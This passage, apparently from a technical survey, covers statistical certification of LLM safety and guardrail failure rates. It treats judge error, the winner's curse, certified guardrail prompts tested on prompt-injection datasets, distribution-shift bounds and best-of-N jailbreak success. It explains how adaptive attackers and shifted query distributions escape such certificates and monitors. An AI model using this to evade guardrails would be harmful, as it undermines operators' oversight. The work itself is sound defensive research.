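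The human labels may also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the estimated $t$ and $f$ would then describe how well the judge agrees with the annotator rather than with the truth. Polling a model judge several times and taking a vote is a weak remedy because the votes are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to such votes. At a correlation of 0.5, nine votes carry only as much information as 1.8 independent votes.

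A bound on the judge's overall error rate gives a cruder correction. If the judge is wrong on at most a share $e$ of responses, $p$ and $p_J$ differ by at most $e$. On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labeled examples, the best bounds that Lamb and colleagues obtained for their five judges range from 16.9% to 22.6%. Even with the lowest of these, the true failure rate could be almost 20% when the judged rate is 3%.

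### Choosing a system on its own test data

Suppose that 20 versions of a system all fail on 10% of queries, and that a tester runs each version on 50 queries. Any one version has a 3.4% chance of failing at most once, which would put its one-sided 95% upper limit at 9.1% or lower, below the true rate. This chance is within the 5% error rate that the method allows. But if the versions' failures are unrelated, there is a 50% chance that at least one version gets such a lucky result, and a tester who picks the version with the fewest failures will then pick a lucky one. The bound fails because the tester chose the version by its test results, even though every query was drawn independently and every calculation was correct. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies this effect, known as the winner's curse, in rankings of language models.

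If the tester fixes the list of candidates before seeing any results, the Bonferroni correction solves the problem by dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 20 versions, each limit is allowed a 0.25% chance of being wrong instead of 5%, and the chance that any of the 20 is wrong is at most 5%. This makes the bound wider. For 50 runs without a failure, the upper limit rises from 5.8% to 11.3%.

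This correction does not work if the tester writes new candidates after seeing how the old ones scored, because there is no fixed list to count. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how large the resulting error can be. They generated examples with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept attributes that happened to match the labels in both the training data and a separate holdout sample, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the same holdout sample was over 63% because it combined many small chance matches.

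Reuse is often less harmful than this. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites a study of more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, which found little evidence of severe overfitting. It also cites image-recognition benchmarks that were repeated with fresh data, where absolute accuracy shifted but the models' relative progress largely held. These findings are reassuring for ranking models, but less so for certificates, which make claims about the absolute rate.

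### Reusing a sample safely

Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that limits what the analyst can learn from the holdout sample. The analyst submits a candidate, and the algorithm compares the candidate's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout sample. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, the analyst needs a new sample. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy, but the experiment used a tighter tolerance than the proof covers.

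Dwork and colleagues also give a counting argument for revealing little. If all the answers so far amount to $k$ bits, they can have led to at most $2^k$ different next candidates. A correction for $2^k$ candidates is therefore valid, even though nobody listed them.

Lamb and colleagues use a similar count to train and certify a judge on the same data. Their PAC-Bayes bound combines the judge's error on the sample with a penalty for complexity, measured by the number of bits needed to describe what the judge learned. They start from an existing judge and train a very small update, which for one 8-billion-parameter model can be described in 80 bits. Choosing the best of nine settings after seeing the data adds four bits to this count.

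The penalty matters less as the sample grows. For the smallest Llama Guard model, the bound was 39.4% on Egida, which has 792 examples, while the error on separate test data was 20.4%. On the larger BeaverTails dataset, the bound was 22.6% and the test error was 21.3%. Updates made with LoRA, a standard training method, needed at least 800,000 bits on BeaverTails and gave a vacuous bound of 100%.

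For repeated questions about one holdout sample, the proven margins of error have often been too wide to be useful. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that these margins were often wider than those from splitting the data and using a fresh piece for each question. Their method, Guess-and-Check, lets the analyst guess an answer and its margin of error by any means, then checks the guess against the holdout sample. If the guess passes, the method releases it unchanged; otherwise, it releases a rounded answer from the holdout sample and makes later checks stricter. An analyst who mostly guesses well can keep asking questions indefinitely.

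### Two procedures for certifying a guardrail

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use the Bonferroni correction in one procedure and Guess-and-Check in another. A guardrail is a filter that blocks or allows an AI system's inputs or outputs. The guardrail they test is a general-purpose model with a system prompt that instructs it to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. A failure is an attack that the guardrail allows, and the datasets' labels determine which inputs are attacks. They look for a system prompt that allows as much harmless material as possible while keeping the missed-attack rate below a target with 90% confidence. They split each dataset at random, using 20% to write prompts, 60% to certify them and 20% for a final test.

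The simpler procedure, CPS, uses an automatic optimizer to write 20 prompts from the training data. CPS then computes a Clopper–Pearson upper limit for each prompt on the certification data, with the 10% error allowance divided by 20. Among the prompts whose limit is below the target, it picks the one that allows the largest number of harmless inputs.

The correction for testing several candidate prompts makes certification much stricter when data are scarce. Deepset, a collection of prompt injections (inputs that try to override a model's instructions), has only 149 attacks for certification. At a 10% target, a prompt chosen in advance could miss nine of them and still pass, but a prompt tested as one of 20 candidates could miss only five.

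CRISP, the other procedure, writes new prompts in response to earlier results. In each of up to 20 rounds, a language model rewrites one certified prompt to block fewer harmless inputs and one uncertified prompt to miss fewer attacks. It sees examples only from the training data. Guess-and-Check then handles each new prompt as follows:

1. It computes an upper limit from the training data. If this is above the target, the prompt fails and the certification data stay untouched.
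2. Otherwise it computes the same limit from the certification attacks. If the training limit is the higher of the two, it releases the training limit.
3. If not, it releases a rounded figure from the certification data plus a margin, and records a failed check. After too many of these the search stops.

The proof treats the search as a tree. Once the training data and the rewriting model's random choices are fixed, each possible series of answers leads to exactly one next prompt. The certification data only determine which branch the search follows, so CRISP can spread its 10% allowance over the whole tree in advance.

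The table gives the missed-attack rates on the final test data. BIPIA is a larger dataset whose attacks are hidden in documents and other outside content. A dash means the procedure certified nothing.

| Guardrail model and dataset | Procedure | 10% target | 20% target | 30% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | CPS | 6% | 12% | 25% |
| | CRISP | 2% | 11% | 20% |
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | CPS | – | 5% | 16% |
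| | CRISP | 2% | 13% | 11% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | CPS | – | – | 17% |
| | CRISP | 1% | 14% | 18% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | CPS | – | 9% | 15% |
| | CRISP | 4% | 5% | 9% |

All 20 certified prompts met their targets. CPS certified no prompt in four of the twelve settings, three of them at the 10% target. A small sample helps explain the failures on Deepset, but not the one on BIPIA at the 20% target. With 903 attacks for certification, a prompt could pass there with an observed rate of roughly 16%, but none of the 20 prompts tested did. CRISP found a prompt in every setting, but its prompts sometimes blocked many harmless inputs. At the 10% target with gpt-4o-mini, its BIPIA prompt blocked 42% of them, while the CPS prompt blocked 16%.

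A single split tests the guarantee only once, so Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits at the 20% target and in all 50 at the 30% target. Every certified prompt met its target on the test data. The guarantee requires only a 90% success rate, so the method is conservative.

These tests check the arithmetic and the handling of reuse, but not whether the sample represents later attacks, because a random split makes the test data resemble the certification data by design. A random split can also hide clustering, because variants of one jailbreak template can land on both sides and the guardrail will then look equally good on both. Jawad and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but some attacks in another of their datasets, on leaked system prompts, came from such templates.

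Jawad and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their procedures need labeled attacks and labeled harmless inputs. The guarantee covers only guardrails that give a yes-or-no answer without random sampling. It does not extend to attackers who adapt, including those in a separate experiment who try many variants of an attack. A change in the mix of attacks or in the user population can also invalidate the guarantee.

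## How much change in the queries a bound can absorb

A certificate for $D$ can still give a bound on $p_Q$, the failure rate under another distribution $Q$, if the distance between $D$ and $Q$ is limited. The tester calculates the highest failure rate that any $Q$ within the limit could produce, which gives a weaker bound than the one for $D$. The system and the judge must stay the same, so that each query keeps its chance of failing and only the frequencies of queries change. How much weaker the bound becomes depends on how the tester measures the distance.

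### Total variation and the density ratio

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of queries:

$$d_{TV}(D,Q) = \max_A \left|Q(A) - D(A)\right| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q \left|Q(q) - D(q)\right|.$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no query in common. The queries on which the system fails are one such set, so their probability can rise by at most this distance:

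$$p_Q \le p + d_{TV}(D,Q).$$

A distance of 0.05 raises a certified bound of 1% to 6% and one of 0.01% to about 5%, so most of the effort spent certifying a very low rate is wasted.

The density ratio $w(q) = Q(q)/D(q)$ gives a bound that multiplies instead of adding. If no query becomes more than $B$ times as likely, then failures as a whole become at most $B$ times as likely, and

$$p_Q \le B\,p.$$

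With $B = 5$, a certified risk of 0.01% becomes 0.05%. The bound needs a finite $B$, so it fails if $Q$ contains even one query that $D$ could never produce, because the ratio for that query is infinite.

Musa's telephone system shows how different the two results can be. Its failure rate was 0.3% overall but 2% in an office that sends only faxes. Faxes make up 15% of operations overall, so each is 6.7 times as likely in that office. The density-ratio bound is therefore 6.7 × 0.3%, or 2%, which matches the true rate. The total variation distance is 0.85, because the other 85% of operations never occur in that office. Adding this to the overall failure rate gives a bound of 85.3%.

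### The Hellinger bound

The Hellinger distance $H$ compares the square roots of the probabilities:

$$H^2(D,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q \left(\sqrt{D(q)} - \sqrt{Q(q)}\right)^2 = 1 - \sum_q \sqrt{D(q)\,Q(q)}.$$

It is also 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those with no query in common. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, used it to bound the worst average loss over every $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ of $D$. Earlier methods required the model to be smooth in a technical sense that is hard to verify for large neural networks. This one requires only that the loss has a maximum, so it works for any system that a tester can run and score. For a pass/fail loss the theorem becomes

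$$p_Q \le p + 2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2p),$$

as long as $\rho^2 \le 1 - \sqrt{p}$.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of angles. We can draw each distribution as an arrow with one coordinate per query, equal to the square root of that query's probability. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so every arrow has length 1, and the sum $\sum_q \sqrt{D(q)Q(q)}$ is the cosine of the angle between the arrows for $D$ and $Q$. Since this sum equals $1 - H^2$, a distance $H$ of at most $\rho$ means an angle of at most $\theta = \arccos(1-\rho^2)$.

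The failure rate is an angle as well. Suppose first that each query either always fails or never does. The squared coordinates of the failing queries add up to $p$, so the arrow for $D$ makes an angle $a = \arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with the closest arrow that gives those queries no probability. Moving from $D$ to $Q$ can turn the arrow by at most $\theta$, which brings the angle to at most $a + \theta$. The worst failure rate is therefore

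$$p_Q \le \sin^2\!\left(\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \arccos(1-\rho^2)\right).$$

Substituting $p = \sin^2 a$ and $1-\rho^2 = \cos\theta$ into the theorem gives the same expression. If the system's responses are random, the argument applies to query-response pairs instead of queries. The formula holds while $a + \theta$ is at most a right angle. Beyond that, some permitted $Q$ could consist entirely of failures, so the bound is vacuous.

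| Certified failure rate | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 43.8% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 46.9% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 53.7% |
| 7.1% | 16.0% | 27.7% | 70.1% |

The last row starts from the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 50 runs without a failure. A tester can put that limit into the formula and keep the same confidence level, because the worst-case rate rises with $p$. Weber and colleagues also give a finite-sample version for losses that are not pass/fail, which allows for error in the average and the variance.

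At a distance of 0.2, cutting the certified rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many clean runs but lowers the worst case only from 14.0% to 9.6%. No amount of testing on $D$ can bring the worst case below 7.8%.

The $Q$ that raises a 1% failure rate to 14.0% need not contain any new queries. It can contain the same queries, with every failing query 14 times as common and every other query about 13% less common. Someone who knew where the system failed could therefore raise the failure rate this much using only queries from the certified distribution.

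Subtracting the angles in the same geometry gives a lower bound. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, Wang and colleagues' random-node test had a median lower limit of 72.1%. At a distance of 0.2, a certified lower limit of 72.1% would still guarantee a failure rate of at least 44.5%.

Which measure gives the best bound depends on the kind of change:

| Change in the queries | Certified rate | Density-ratio bound | Total variation bound | Hellinger bound |
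|---|---|---|---|---|
| An office sends only faxes | 0.3% | 2.0% | 85% | 89% |
| Half of the traffic becomes 10% more common and the other half 10% less | 1% | 1.1% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| A new attack makes up 1% of traffic | 1% | none | 2.0% | 4.0% |

The density ratio works best when old queries change in frequency, and total variation when a few new ones appear. The Hellinger distance is usable for small changes of either kind.

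### New attacks as a share of traffic

A distance of 0.2 means little to an operator until it corresponds to something in the traffic. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of all queries comes from a new attack that has no query in common with $D$, while the rest still follows $D$. Each old query then has $1-\varepsilon$ times its former probability, the new ones add nothing to the sum of square roots, and

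$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon = 1 - (1-H^2)^2.$$

A distance of 0.1 therefore allows the new attack a 2.0% share of traffic, 0.2 allows 7.8% and 0.5 allows 43.8%. These shares match the 0% row of the first table because, if the system never fails on $D$, the new attack always works in the worst case and the overall failure rate equals the attack's share.

Weber and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and a classifier learned to separate the two groups perfectly. In the test images the colors were reversed, and the classifier failed because it had relied on color more than shape. The two sets had no images in common. When the researchers mixed them in varying proportions, the certified limits stayed fairly close to the actual error. These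 limits were useful because the researchers knew the proportions, but could not have shown in advance that the classifier depended on color.

An operator who can be sure that new attacks are rare does not need the Hellinger distance. If the certified failure rate is 1% and one query in a thousand is an attack, the overall failure rate is at most 1.1%. But this bound on the average would hold even if every attack succeeded, which would mean 1,000 successful attacks a day on a service that handles a million daily queries.

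To bound the attacker's own success rate, $Q$ has to be the distribution of the attacker's queries alone. If the attacker sends only new queries, both distances between $Q$ and $D$ are 1 and the density ratio is infinite, so all three bounds are vacuous. A certificate can therefore give a tight bound on the overall failure rate but no bound on the attacker's success rate for the same traffic.

### Tests at known distances

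C-RAG, the method for models that look up documents, also includes a bound for shifted queries, and this bound has almost the same form as Weber and colleagues' theorem. Kang and colleagues tested it on four standard text-generation datasets with Llama-2-7B, a small open model. They measured risk by how poorly the generated text matched a reference text, so the risk concerned quality rather than safety.

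The experiment created a shift by changing the weights of existing test examples, so the Hellinger distance could be calculated exactly from the old and new weights. The observed risks stayed below the bound, which rose roughly linearly with the distance and remained non-trivial up to $\rho = 0.2$.

This supports the calculation for queries that become more or less common. The experiment didn't test new kinds of queries, because every shifted test set came from the same pool of examples. Even if the bound is just as good for new kinds, a distance of 0.2 covers only the 7.8% share above.

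Weber and colleagues tested a wider range of shifts by generating 100,000 random changes to the mix of categories in a set of small images and a set of Yelp reviews. Some of the changes removed categories or added ones the model had never seen. The actual error rates stayed within the certified limits, usually with a clear margin. The researchers point out that randomly chosen shifts may miss the worst case, which partly explains the margin. An attacker does not choose shifts at random, so the margin is no reason to expect an error rate below the bound.

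### Reweighting old results

A bound for all $Q$ within some distance has to allow for the worst of them. If the tester knows which $Q$ will occur, the old sample can give a much sharper answer. Let $f(q)$ be the system's chance of failing on query $q$. Then

$$p_Q = \sum_q Q(q)\,f(q) = \sum_q D(q)\,w(q)\,f(q),$$

so the tester can estimate $p_Q$ from the old results by counting each one $w(q)$ times. Statisticians call the setting covariate shift: the inputs change in frequency, but the relation between input and outcome does not.

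*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended conformal guarantees to this setting. Its method gives each place in the order a probability proportional to its density ratio, rather than treating every place as equally likely for the new example, so that the old examples can serve as a sample from $Q$. The ratio has to be right only up to a constant factor, because the method rescales the ratios to add up to 1.

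The test used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections and had a coverage target of 90%, meaning that 90% of the prediction intervals should contain the true value. Over 5,000 random splits, the ordinary method achieved 90.2% coverage when the test data resembled the calibration data. Shifting two of the five input variables lowered coverage to 82.2%, and reweighting with the true density ratios brought it back to 90.8%.

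Reweighting works only where the two distributions overlap. If $D$ gives a query zero probability, the tester has no earlier result on that query to weight more heavily. The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues therefore requires that any query with zero probability under $D$ also have zero probability under $Q$. If $Q$ includes a new kind of jailbreak that has zero probability under $D$, this requirement fails, and no choice of weights can fix it.

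Even with full overlap, large weights leave less usable data. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(q_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(q_i)^2}.$$

Suppose a tester has 50 conversations from C3LLM's graph paths and wants the failure rate only for paths with harmful endings. If these make up a fifth of the paths, their density ratio is 5 and the effective sample size is typically 10, the number of conversations with a harmful ending. If none of the 50 conversations had a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 7.1% for graph paths in general but 30.8% for those with harmful endings. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) makes the same point about conformal methods, whose actual coverage varies more when the effective sample is smaller.

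The shift must also not depend on the test results. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that in the standard setting, $Q$ is fixed in advance and does not respond to the calibration data. An extension called feedback covariate shift lets $Q$ depend on that data. Researchers have used it when they choose the new inputs themselves, as in designing molecules, and can then calculate the density ratio. An operator cannot calculate this ratio for inputs that an attacker chooses.

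### The price of estimated weights

In practice the operator has to estimate the density ratio, usually from a sample of the new queries that nobody has scored yet. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, describe a method for doing this with language models:

1. They train a classifier to tell old queries from new ones, and convert its output into a range of plausible density ratios for each query.
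2. They keep each old, scored query with a probability proportional to its estimated ratio. If the largest ratio is $b$, about one query in $b$ survives, and the survivors resemble a sample from the new distribution.
3. They compute a bound from the survivors and then loosen it to allow for error in the ratios.

The last step can loosen the bound considerably. If the widest range of plausible density ratios has width $e$, the method adds $e/(1-e)$ to the share of responses that might exceed any given level of harm. A width of 0.1 adds about 11 percentage points. To certify a failure rate near 1%, the tester would have to know every ratio to within about 0.01.

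Zollo and colleagues tried the method on an attack dataset. They had 40,000 scored queries of the kind a chatbot's users might send, and 38,961 unscored prompts that human testers had written to provoke harmful answers. They wanted to bound the median toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the open model Flan-T5-XXL's answers to the hostile prompts.

| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound from ordinary queries, with no correction | 0.00078 |
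| Bound corrected for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Value on held-out hostile prompts | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was slightly too low, and the corrected one was valid but about 19 times the actual value. The experiment shows that the correction can work on real attack data, but a low median is weak evidence of safety against those attacks, because the median could have been close to zero even if 40% of the hostile prompts had produced extremely toxic answers.

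In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied how much harder certification becomes when the weights are unknown. Their system may decline to answer, but the operator wants it to answer at least a given share of the new traffic, with at most a given share of those answers wrong. The procedure must either guarantee both or issue no certificate. They assume that the density ratio never exceeds a known $B$, which rules out queries from outside the support.

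Even so, they prove that knowing only $B$ is not enough. For some targets, any procedure that stays within the permitted error rate will fail to certify some systems that comfortably meet the requirements, however much data it has. They therefore assume that the tester can sort queries into a fixed list of categories and that the density ratio is constant within each one. The tester then needs to estimate only one ratio per category.

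In a simulation with 1,024 settings, the procedure that knew the true weights issued certificates in 583 settings, and the one that estimated them issued certificates in 8. Neither issued a false certificate. In one setting where both eventually succeeded every time, the procedure with known weights needed 16,384 samples and the one with estimated weights needed about a million, or 64 times as many. Liu and colleagues caution that the procedures also differ in other ways, so weight estimation may not explain the whole gap.

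Another test made a realistic change in the queries, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories. The operator wanted at least 60% of questions answered and at most 10% of the answers wrong. The procedure refused in all 2,000 trials. A later check against the correct answers suggested that it was right to refuse, because at that error rate the weaker of the two models could have answered about 5% of the news questions and the stronger about 21%.

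The assumption about categories is the weak point against an attacker. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues made failing queries more common within each category without changing how common the categories were. The procedure could not detect this and issued false certificates. An attacker who keeps asking about chemistry but uses only the questions that work causes this kind of shift.

### Small shifts of an unknown kind

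Reweighting can handle a large shift if the tester knows its exact form. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, deal with the opposite case, in which the shift is small but its form is unknown. The user fixes a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, for instance by giving older examples less weight. Let $Z$ be the full sequence of $n$ calibration examples and the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new example and the $i$-th one swapped. The loss of coverage is then at most

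$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i}.$$

If the data are exchangeable, swapping two examples leaves the distribution unchanged, so every distance in the bound is zero and the guarantee holds in full. Otherwise, the bound limits how far coverage can fall. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that when all the calibration examples come from $D$ and the new one comes from $Q$, coverage falls by at most $d_{TV}(D,Q)$. A monitor like Conf-Guard, set to stop 90% of attacks, would still stop at least 85% on average if the distribution of attacks shifted by a total variation distance of 0.05.

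Barber and colleagues compare this approach with the density-ratio method of Tibshirani and colleagues, and neither replaces the other. Their weights can't depend on the content of an example, and their method gives no useful guarantee if the shift is large. But the user doesn't need to know the density ratio, and the original guarantee still holds if no shift occurs, whereas the density-ratio method has no guarantee if the user has weighted the data for a shift that didn't occur. On Australian electricity data that drifted over time, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while giving recent data more weight kept coverage near 90%.

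A stronger version of the bound measures the shift in scores instead of the shift in prompts. This matters for text because prompts have so many details that two collections can be almost entirely distinct, with a total variation distance near 1. A conformal method uses only the score of each example, and the distance between two distributions of scores is never larger than the distance between the distributions of the examples themselves. If jailbreaks in a new language have the same distribution of scores as the old ones, the guarantee carries over even if no prompt is the same.

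*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens this further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. In one of its examples, the total variation bound is uninformative because it allows coverage to fall by up to 200 percentage points, but the new bound can still be used to design intervals with 90% coverage.

Working with scores makes the required distance smaller, but the distance remains unknown until someone runs the new attack to see how its scores are distributed. For a pass/fail certificate, the argument becomes circular because the score is the judge's verdict. The total variation distance between verdicts under $D$ and under $Q$ is the difference between $p$ and $p_Q$, which is the quantity the tester wanted to bound.

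### Choosing the distance

All of these results take the distance or the density ratio as an input. The tester has to get it from a source other than the calibration sample, which contains only queries from $D$.

When the shift only changes how common known categories are, the tester can calculate the distance from their frequencies. An operator with good records of ordinary traffic may be able to do this. Estimating the distance between two collections of free text is much harder. Weber and colleagues describe estimating Hellinger distances from realistic data as largely an open problem, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating total variation impractical without the underlying probabilities. Any estimate would also describe only the sampled traffic, and next month's traffic may be farther from the test queries.

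An operator could try to enforce a limit on attackers' share of traffic instead of estimating that share. For example, the service could restrict how many queries new accounts can send. If attacks come only from new accounts, and attackers can't get hold of older ones, this gives a sound bound on the overall failure rate, but not on how often an attack succeeds.

There is no comparable way to limit the attacker's own distribution, because the attacker chooses it, often after seeing how the system responds, and can move it as far from $D$ as they like. Even within the support of $D$, an attacker who repeats one successful conversation can produce a density ratio in the billions. Zollo and colleagues doubt that anyone can sample from a truly adversarial distribution, which "would not be adversarial if it was easily anticipated". They see no clear way to offer a non-trivial bound when the shift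 is arbitrary and no data from the new distribution exist.

Instead of guessing $\rho$, a tester can solve for the largest value that keeps the risk tolerable. If the certified rate is 1% and the operator can tolerate 5%, the Hellinger bound covers every $Q$ within a distance of about 0.089. The certificate can state this distance as its margin, which stays correct whatever happens later. Whether real traffic will stay within the margin is a separate judgment about users and attackers, which the operator must support with other evidence.

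## Attackers who try many times

The density-ratio bound works well against an attacker who draws queries from the certified distribution $D$, as the tester did, and keeps drawing until one succeeds. This attacker needs only a script that sends queries. The number of draws also limits the density ratio, so a certificate for a single query gives a bound for the whole series.

### The gain from N draws

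Suppose an attacker draws $N$ queries independently from $D$, ranks them by some rule and keeps the best one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out how likely each candidate is to be the one kept. They had in mind developers who generate several responses to a prompt and use the best, but the calculation is the same for queries. Let $F(q)$ be the chance that a single draw ranks no higher than $q$, and $F^-(q)$ the chance that it ranks strictly lower. If different queries never tie, $q$ wins when no draw ranks above it and at least one draw is $q$ itself, so

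$$D^{(N)}(q) = F(q)^N - F^-(q)^N.$$

The difference between $F(q)$ and $F^-(q)$ is $D(q)$, which we can take out as a factor:

$$D^{(N)}(q) = D(q)\left[F^{N-1} + F^{N-2}F^- + \dots + (F^-)^{N-1}\right] \le N\,D(q).$$

The bracket has $N$ terms, each at most 1. Keeping the best of $N$ draws therefore makes no query more than $N$ times as likely, whatever the ranking rule, so the risk is at most $Np$.

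An attacker who can see which query worked will keep that one, and comes away with nothing only if all $N$ draws fail to work. For independent draws, the chance of success is exactly

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

| Failure rate per query | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

At a rate of 0.1%, the simple bound $Np$ gives 10% for 100 tries, close to the exact 9.5%. For 1,000 tries it gives 100%, which is vacuous. But the bound holds even if the attacker's draws are not independent, as long as each one follows $D$, because the chance that at least one works cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, which is $Np$.

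As with the Hellinger bound, a tester can put the certified upper limit on $p$ into either formula. Fifty runs without a failure give an upper limit of 7.1% for one query and 52% for ten. To certify at 95% one-sided confidence that an attacker with 1,000 independent tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the tester needs about 58,400 runs without a failure, or roughly 58 per try.

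$N$ has to include every attacker's tries. If 200 attackers make 50 tries each, the chance that at least one succeeds is the chance for 10,000 tries. The formula gives only the chance of finding a query that works, and attackers can then reuse or publish that query. With a failure rate of 0.01% and 100 tries, an attacker finds a working query about 1% of the time, but that query can produce any number of harmful responses.

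### Quantilizers and turn-by-turn selection

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers uses the same inequality to limit the harm from an AI system with a flawed objective. A system that always picks the highest-scoring action may pick an extreme one that its designers never considered. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, choosing from the top 10% guarantees an expected harm at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

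Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states a lemma that choosing from the top fraction $f$ makes no action more than $1/f$ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. Choosing from the top 1% therefore makes an action at most 100 times as likely, which is the same cap as for keeping the best of 100 draws. Like a certificate, the guarantee does not cover actions that have zero probability under the trusted distribution. A strategy that sometimes takes such an action can do unlimited harm, according to a theorem that Carey credits to Taylor.

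The factor compounds when the attacker selects more than once within a conversation. Suppose the attacker tries ten versions of each message, keeps the most promising reply and continues from there. Each turn can become ten times as likely, so a five-turn conversation can become 100,000 times as likely, although the attacker has sent only 50 messages. The bound $Np$ with $N = 50$ does not cover this, because it applies only when each try is a complete conversation that starts afresh.

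### One harmful goal or many

The formula $1-(1-p)^N$ also assumes that every try is a fresh draw from all of $D$, including a fresh choice of harmful goal. Many attackers instead keep trying for the same goal. Let $\theta_i$ be the chance that a single try at goal $i$ succeeds. If $p$ is the average of the $\theta_i$, the share of goals that attackers reach within $N$ tries is the average of $1-(1-\theta_i)^N$.

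This function is concave, meaning that it flattens as $\theta$ rises. Going from 0% to 1% per try makes a large difference over 100 tries, while going from 10% to 11% makes almost none, because the attacker would nearly always have succeeded anyway. For a concave function, the average of the results is never higher than the result for the average, so

$$\text{average of } \left[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^N.$$

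The gap can be very large. In each row below, the average success rate for a single try is 0.1%.

| How the goals differ | 100 tries per goal | 1,000 tries per goal |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed on 0.1% of tries | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Half succeed on 0.2%, half never | 9.1% | 43.2% |
| One in ten succeeds on 1%, the rest never | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| One in a thousand always succeeds, the rest never | 0.1% | 0.1% |

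A limit computed from $1-(1-p)^N$ therefore stays valid as an average over goals, and is often cautious, but it doesn't hold for every goal. In the third row, an attacker pursuing one of the weak goals succeeds 63% of the time within 100 tries. Bounding that attacker's success requires a certificate for that goal alone, like the ones Wang and colleagues computed for each of their targets.

### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

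Testers can seldom run thousands of tries at every goal, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from fewer. The obvious method, measuring each goal's success rate over 100 tries and putting it into the formula, tends to give too low an answer. If 0.5% of tries at a goal succeed, there is a 61% chance that all 100 will fail. The method then predicts that the goal will never be reached, although 1,000 tries would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time.

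Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by modeling all the goals together. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success rates $\theta_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, here called $a$ and $b$. Averaging over that distribution gives, for large $N$,

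$$\text{share of goals not reached} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The exponent $a$ is small when many goals have success rates close to zero, because these are the goals that hold out longest. The main version of the method has three steps:

1. Make $n$ tries at every goal and count the successes.
2. Find the values of $a$ and $b$ that make those counts most likely.
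3. Take the share of goals still unreached after $n$ tries and multiply it by $(n/N)^a$.

One attack in the experiment randomly scrambles letters and changes capitalization until a request gets through. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the two judges, the fitted $a$ was 0.37. At that value, multiplying the number of tries by ten leaves about 43% of the remaining goals unreached. If a quarter of the goals are unreached after 100 tries, about 11% should be unreached after 1,000.

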